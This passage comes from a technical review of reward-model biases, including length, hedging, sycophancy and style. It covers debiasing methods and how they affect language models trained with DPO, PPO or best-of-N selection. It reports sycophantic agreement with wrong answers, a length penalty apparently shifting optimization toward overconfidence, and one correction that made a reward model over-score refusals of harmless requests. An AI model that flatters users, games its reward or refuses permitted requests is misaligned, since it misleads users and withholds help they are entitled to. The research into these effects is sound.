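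That removal also weakened a preference that Fein and colleagues consider correct. When a reward model can identify the right answer, it should score the direct version above the hedged one. The four newer models did so in 85% to 100% of cases before removal but only 56% to 77% afterwards, depending on the model and dataset. As Fein and colleagues emphasize, the models still favoured directness more often when they could identify the right answer than when they could not, but they lost much of the appropriate preference along with the inappropriate one.

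A related test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether the confidence rating a reward model preferred matched its ability to pick the right answer. Fully removing the direction raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen 8B model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model and from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI's. At half strength, the correlation did not fall for either Llama-based model. Full removal discarded useful information along this direction in reward models that were already fairly well calibrated.

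Removal also reduced position bias, but not in every model. On multiple-choice GSM8K, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but barely changed for Skywork's Llama model, going from 7.6 to 7.7.

### Sycophancy and model style

Fein and colleagues classify two biases as too complex for this method, one of which is agreement with the user. They took questions that a reward model could answer correctly on its own and added "I think the answer is…" followed by a wrong answer. The reward models then preferred the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

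Removing an agreement direction lowered harmful agreement in 17 of 20 model-dataset pairs. It also lowered helpful agreement, where the reward model was wrong and the user was right, in 18. For Skywork's Qwen 8B model on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, harmful agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0% and helpful agreement from 57.0% to 16.8%.

Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with useful signals, but part of the problem is the goal they set for the correction. A reward model that ignored the user's opinion would keep its wrong answers and score close to zero on helpful agreement. The opinion is informative when the reward model is uncertain, so discarding it lowers accuracy even if a method does so cleanly. The correction also sometimes failed to remove the opinion's influence. For the AllenAI model on GSM8K, harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

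The other bias is a preference for text that resembles a particular language model's writing. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues calculated how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the other nine, then correlated this with the reward across 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. All five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The analysis does not control for answer quality, which may explain some of these correlations.

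The evidence that a bias resists removal is weaker for style than for agreement. Fein and colleagues do not report removing a style direction and measuring the rewards again. They applied iterative null-space projection, the method Joshi and colleagues used on word overlap, and measured how well a classifier could detect each bias before and after one round. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62 for style, and from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77 for length. By this measure, one direction captured style about as completely as length.

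### What removal cost on RewardBench 2

The table gives each reward model's accuracy before removal and the change, in points, after Fein and colleagues removed each direction.

| Reward model | Before | Length | Position | Hedging | Confidence | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 79.8 | −1.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
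| Skywork, Llama 8B | 89.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 85.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 69.8 | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −1.7 |

Removing all four biases lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on average, the same as removing length bias alone. DeBERTa's accuracy was near chance from the start, so it could not fall much further. Among the other models, the AllenAI model lost the most, at 1.9 points.

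Fein and colleagues describe every result as statistically no worse than the original, using a margin of five points, which they chose to match the spread among the top reward models on the leaderboard. That margin is lenient here, because a method could lose three points and still pass, and most of the NLI accuracy drops on MNLI were smaller than that. The study also includes no accuracy figures for held-out preference pairs.

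Removing the length, position and hedging biases together from Skywork's Qwen 8B model also roughly halved the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers, from 10.7 to 5.5. Accuracy doesn't show this change because the model's rankings hardly changed, but a language model trained on these rewards would respond to the size of the differences as well as to the order.

### Fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs

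Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For each bias, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each to add the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions in the final pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the standard.

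Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five biases. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. On vagueness and jargon, they disagreed with people more than half the time. On lists, they disagreed on 12.6% of pairs, because people liked the lists too.

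The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs where only one answer used a list, annotators chose the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, so jargon was a much weaker cue in the data than the reward models' errors suggest.

To correct a reward model's bias toward a feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer had that feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, then trained the model to prefer the original chosen answer over the altered one. They needed only 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each bias. For lists and jargon, they mixed in 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

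| Bias | Change in how often the reward model prefers the biased version | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Debiasing weakened the reward models' preference for every feature, but it clearly brought them closer to people's judgements only for vagueness and jargon. The vagueness result calls for some caution because the researchers judged those pairs themselves. The training and test pairs also came from similar rewriting prompts, so the gains may be smaller on answers that are naturally vague or full of jargon.

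Bharadwaj et al. attribute the increases for lists and sycophancy to overcorrection. Before debiasing, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery slightly less. In every new pair, the answer with the added feature is the worse one, so training lowers the reward for that feature whether or not there is a bias to correct. He et al. saw an extreme version of this in NLI when they trained BERT only on exceptions to the overlap rule.

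The sycophancy result also depends on the standard used to judge it. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a reward model as wrong if it rates flattery lower than people do. Fein and colleagues judge agreement by whether the answer is correct, and by that standard the same change could be an improvement.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test whether training a reward model against one bias, such as jargon, also reduces another, such as vagueness. They tested each single-bias model only on its own bias and on RewardBench, where average scores stayed about the same. They also combined 500 training pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. Disagreement with people fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, close to the results of the three separate corrections, so the corrections are evidently compatible. RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9%.

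### Evidence on untargeted biases

The closest counterpart to the NLI comparison comes from Shinoda and colleagues, who tested two corrections for length bias on overlap, exclamation marks and other features. Li and colleagues covered length, sycophancy and formatting, but in separate experiments that tested each correction only on the bias it was designed to correct.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 papers on reducing such biases in reward models and in language models trained on preferences. They checked whether each paper measured untargeted biases in a language model's answers after training or selection with the corrected reward. A few papers tracked length or refusals, but none measured enough other features to rule out that the correction had shifted the bias to another feature. None measured expressed confidence, which Lamparth and colleagues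 consider a likely feature for the bias to shift to.

Their survey found one case in which correcting for style bias seems to have made a reward model score refusals too highly. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet retrained the model on reweighted pairs to reduce style bias, its accuracy fell by 44 points on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons for harmless requests that sound harmful. The reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

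Length corrections in particular could plausibly have such side effects. Hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty could add to the penalty that reward models already give it. Length is also related to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people describing a conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault. Adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty would give them a small advantage. The association is observational, though, and it disappeared when the models gave a separate one-word verdict on who was at fault.

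Lamparth and colleagues penalized length and then measured other biases directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. On trivia questions, the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84% while its accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model gave up a correct answer when challenged, did not change significantly.

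Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization moving from length to confidence. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the fall in accuracy, and they did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence once they penalized length. A strong penalty may have damaged the model's answers in some other way, although the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. The average accuracy at the strongest setting is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

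A reward-model version of the NLI table would still leave some failures of debiasing undetected. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction with identical scores on a fixed set of answers can succeed, shift the bias or overcorrect, depending on which language model developers then train with it. They construct four starting models for which the outcomes differ, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

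The methods in this section lack even the simpler table. Fein and colleagues have not reported whether removing the length direction changes the penalty on hedging or the tendency to agree with users, and Bharadwaj and colleagues have not reported how their length-corrected models score on flattery or vagueness. Both groups have released their code and data, and removing a direction requires no retraining, so the first comparison would mostly involve rerunning existing tests.

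## Language models trained on rewards from debiased models

Developers care about a reward model's accuracy mainly because they use the scores to train a language model or choose among its answers. In the published experiments, a reward model's overall benchmark score poorly predicts how well the resulting language model does. How often the reward model prefers the longer answer on the training prompts is a better predictor, but the effect of this preference on win rates depends on whether the win rates are adjusted for length.

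### How best-of-N selection and preference optimization use rewards

In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest reward. The language model's weights stay the same.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. The reward model only determines which answer is preferred, for example by selecting the best and worst of five.

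Both methods use only the order of the rewards within a prompt, so a correction has an effect only if it changes which answers rank highest or lowest. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, also uses the size of the rewards.

### Win rates after training on corrected rewards

Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B with DPO. For each of the 60,000 prompts mentioned earlier, a reward model picked the best and worst of the language model's own answers, and the language model was trained on those two. The reward models were GRM and FsfairX, with and without each correction, and INF, an uncorrected model with 70 billion parameters.

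They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares a model's answers with answers GPT-4-turbo wrote. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins. The length-controlled win rate is a regression estimate of how often it would win if both answers were equally long. The second column below gives the share of training pairs in which the reward model preferred the longer answer. Each of the last two columns gives the length-controlled rate, the raw rate and the average answer length in characters.

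| Reward model | Longer answer preferred | Llama-3 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 26.1 / 32.1 / 1,968 | 48.4 / 40.2 / 1,507 |
| GRM | 54.9% | 37.5 / 47.5 / 2,193 | 58.8 / 57.2 / 1,779 |
| + length penalty | 25.7% | 44.5 / 40.2 / 1,571 | 61.5 / 50.0 / 1,400 |
| + regression | 52.7% | 39.8 / 47.6 / 2,119 | 59.9 / 55.6 / 1,659 |
| + neuron editing | 51.7% | 41.9 / 50.1 / 2,201 | 59.2 / 56.6 / 1,739 |
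| FsfairX | 63.2% | 37.8 / 49.7 / 2,368 | 55.3 / 58.6 / 1,931 |
| + length penalty | 41.1% | 44.0 / 46.9 / 1,881 | 61.0 / 54.6 / 1,611 |
| + regression | 41.7% | 43.1 / 47.1 / 1,929 | 60.6 / 51.3 / 1,522 |
| + neuron editing | 63.4% | 39.5 / 51.2 / 2,345 | 57.8 / 60.5 / 1,923 |
| INF | 50.8% | 40.6 / 49.6 / 2,201 | 59.0 / 61.5 / 1,919 |

When Llama-3 was trained on GRM's rewards, the length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.53% to 44.49% but lowered the raw win rate from 47.47% to 40.18%. Answers shrank from 2,193 characters to 1,571, well below their length before any DPO. The penalty moved the two rates in opposite directions in all four combinations of reward model and language model, and regression did so in three. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10, the penalty and regression each lowered the score in three of the four combinations.

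Neuron editing raised both rates on Llama-3 with GRM's rewards, to 41.89% and 50.13%. It did little for Gemma-2, whose length-controlled rate rose by 0.4 points while its raw rate fell by 0.6 and its MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.89. With FsfairX's rewards, both rates rose for both language models, even though neuron editing had hardly changed how often FsfairX preferred the longer answer.

Some of these gains may be noise. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a raw win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, not counting variation between training runs. In one test on Llama-3, Shinoda and colleagues left out the edits for exclamation marks, which affect only 100 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons. The length-controlled win rate fell from 39.49% to 37.06%, below the 37.78% reached with no correction. Either those 100 neurons have a large effect, or the score can move by two points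 by chance.

### Benchmark accuracy as a guide to the trained model

INF had the highest scores on RewardBench (96.6%) and RM-Bench (75.0%), but its rewards did not produce the best language models overall. On Llama-3, four of the eight smaller configurations led to a higher length-controlled rate than INF, and three led to a higher raw rate. On Gemma-2, INF led to the highest raw rate, 61.51%.

Shinoda and colleagues conclude that average benchmark accuracy did not correlate with the quality of the trained models. Their figures support this for the length-controlled rate, whose correlation with total accuracy on either benchmark lies between −0.1 and 0.3 across the nine reward-model configurations.

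The share of training pairs in which the reward model preferred the longer answer is far more informative. It correlates at 0.98 with the length of Llama-3's answers and at 0.90 with the length of Gemma-2's. For both language models, it correlates at about −0.86 with the length-controlled win rate and at between 0.8 and 0.9 with the raw win rate. These figures are rough because eight of the nine configurations are versions of two reward models, but the pattern is the same for both language models.

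This share also explains results that RM-Bench scores would not predict. Regression raised FsfairX's Hard accuracy by 30 points and the penalty raised it by 10, yet the two corrections had similar effects on the length-controlled rate. They had reduced FsfairX's preference for longer answers on the training pairs by almost the same amount. For GRM, regression changed Hard accuracy much more than the penalty did, but it hardly changed the preference for longer answers on the training pairs, and the resulting language models changed little. The effect of regression varies with the data, as it did between the two benchmarks. Developers can measure the share on their own training prompts before any training, without human labels.

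### Exclamation marks after length correction

Correcting rewards for length can also change the trained model's style. On MT-Bench questions, Gemma-2 used an average of 0.42 exclamation marks per answer before DPO and 0.50 after training on GRM's uncorrected rewards. The average rose to 0.62 with regression and to 0.66 with the length penalty, even though the length penalty made answers shorter. With neuron editing, which also targets exclamation marks, the average was 0.49.

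The increase did not occur with FsfairX's rewards, where the averages stayed between 0.20 and 0.25. The penalty had reduced the share of training pairs in which GRM preferred the answer with more exclamation marks from 67.6% to 59.0%, so a stronger preference for them in those pairs did not cause the increase. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a few answers with unusually many exclamation marks could account for much of the difference.

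### Selection and training with FiMi-RM

Zhao and colleagues used their reward models to select the best of eight answers and to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those from the same language model without selection or DPO. Each cell in the table gives the length-controlled win rate, the raw win rate and the average length in characters.

| Reward model | Best of 8, Qwen2.5 | Best of 8, Gemma-2 | DPO, Qwen2.5 | DPO, Gemma-2 |
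|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3 / 73.8 / 638 | 62.9 / 65.8 / 756 | 58.6 / 61.7 / 1,089 | 57.4 / 59.8 / 1,135 |
| Length penalty | 69.2 / 74.5 / 620 | 62.7 / 65.6 / 712 | 57.7 / 62.9 / 980 | 57.8 / 60.0 / 1,077 |
| ODIN | 71.4 / 75.6 / 512 | 63.5 / 65.2 / 684 | 58.9 / 63.2 / 1,044 | 58.0 / 61.2 / 905 |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6 / 76.4 / 543 | 66.7 / 67.8 / 534 | 62.2 / 67.3 / 757 | 59.5 / 61.6 / 773 |

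FiMi-RM had the highest win rates of both kinds in all four settings, even though it had the lowest held-out accuracy of the four reward models on Qwen, and ODIN had the highest on Gemma. Accuracy on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer was a better predictor of win rates. Ranking the four Qwen reward models by this accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by length-controlled win rate in best-of-8 selection.

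A small loss of held-out accuracy therefore did no visible harm here. Shorter answers also did not reduce the raw win rate, although they usually did in the experiments of Shinoda and colleagues. One possible reason is that Zhao and colleagues began with base models and gave them only a short round of supervised training, so the extra length may have been mostly padding that even a judge that favors detail would not reward.

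They also tested the DPO models on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit. FiMi-RM raised accuracy from 17.4% to 19.0% on Qwen and from 18.0% to 19.6% on Gemma. Each gain is only eight or nine prompts out of about 500.

### Tests with checkable answers

Huang and colleagues ran DPO with much the same recipe as Shinoda's group, using FsfairX and a different GRM reward model, and found larger gains from regression. With FsfairX's rewards, regression raised Llama-3's length-controlled win rate by 9.6 points, from 41.8% to 51.4%, compared with 5.3 points in Shinoda's later study. Regression beat the length penalty in all four of Huang's combinations but did worse than it in all four of Shinoda's. Huang's main results omit raw win rates, so they do not show whether these fell.

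More useful are their average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, which do not depend on a judge's taste in length:

| Language model and reward model | No DPO | Uncorrected | Length penalty | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, FsfairX | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3, GRM | 62.7 | 60.9 | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-2, FsfairX | 63.7 | 58.9 | 60.5 | 60.8 |
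| Gemma-2, GRM | 63.7 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.3 |

DPO lowered the average in every case, and the corrections recovered about a quarter to two-thirds of the loss. This is some of the best evidence that removing length bias helps a trained model, rather than only raising its length-adjusted score.

Li and colleagues trained two language models with PPO and tested them on nine such benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 62.8% before this training. Its average rose to 66.2% with DIR's rewards and to 63.3% with a Skywork reward model without the correction, but fell to 61.4% with a length penalty. A weaker Llama-3 model started at 55.7% and rose to 59.3% with DIR, 56.9% with Skywork and 56.5% with the penalty.

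The first of these gains depends heavily on one benchmark, TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Training with most of the other reward models also raised accuracy there by at least 14 points. Training on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to teach a model that many facts, so the models probably just learned to answer in the format the test requires. Without TriviaQA, DIR's gain over the starting model is 0.9 points. The weaker model's gain is spread over more of the benchmarks and is still about 3.5 points without TriviaQA.

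DIR also did well when language models judged the answers. On AlpacaEval, the Llama-3.1 model trained with DIR had a raw win rate of 31.3% and a length-controlled win rate of 19.7%, compared with 29.4% and 13.2% for Skywork. For the weaker model, DIR had a lower raw rate than Skywork (9.5% against 10.2%) but a higher length-controlled rate (5.5% against 3.9%).

Of the length-debiased reward models that Li and colleagues used for PPO, DIR had the highest RM-Bench total and also gave the best results after PPO. RM-Bench totals did not correctly predict the order of the other models, since ALBM had the lowest total but came second to DIR on the nine benchmarks with Llama-3.1. The stronger setting of DIR had a still higher RM-Bench total but a lower RewardBench score, so using it for PPO would have been a more direct test of which benchmark to trust. However, their main experiments all use the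 milder setting.

### Correlations for RM-Bench and RewardBench

Liu and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores on RM-Bench predict the performance of language models trained against them. They took four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 project, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and four language models trained against them with PPO. They compared the reward models' accuracy in mathematics, safety and code with the language models' results on tests of the same skills. They used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, because answers containing code tend to share one style.

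The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, one for each reward model in each of three domains. With so few points, chance could easily produce the difference between the two correlations, and the points are not independent because they all come from the same four reward models. Choosing Hard accuracy for some domains and Normal accuracy for another could also have inflated the benchmark's correlation.

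In a separate comparison, reward models with higher Hard accuracy on chat prompts led to language models whose win rates depended less on length and Markdown. This comparison also included only four reward models.

These reward models also differed in their training data, and none was a debiased version of another. A reward model may have high Hard accuracy because it recognizes errors well or because it favours short, plain answers. A correlation among ordinary reward models mostly reflects differences in how well they recognize errors. It therefore gives little reason to expect that a correction that raises Hard accuracy by reversing the bias will lead to a better language model.

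### Language models as judges

Language models, which also favor certain lengths and styles, judged the open-ended answers in all of these DPO and PPO experiments. The length-controlled rate adjusts only for length. In the study by Shinoda and colleagues, training on GRM's uncorrected rewards raised the average number of bold-text markers in Gemma-2's MT-Bench answers from 14.8 to 21.2, and with the three corrections it was still between 18.3 and 20.1. Some of the improvement over the untrained model may therefore come from formatting that the judge favors.

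Adjusting for length also requires deciding how much length should count. Hu (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length affects these judgements through the amount of information in an answer. The length-controlled rate is too low when longer answers win because they are more informative, and the raw rate is too high when they win because the judge favours padding.

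The length penalty's results with GRM on Llama-3 could thus count as a seven-point gain or a seven-point loss. Hu proposes comparing answers only with reference answers of similar length, which avoids estimating what would happen at equal length. But this would not show whether the user wanted the longer answer. To find that out, people would have to compare the 1,571-character answers with the 2,193-character ones, on some prompts that call for detail and others that do not.
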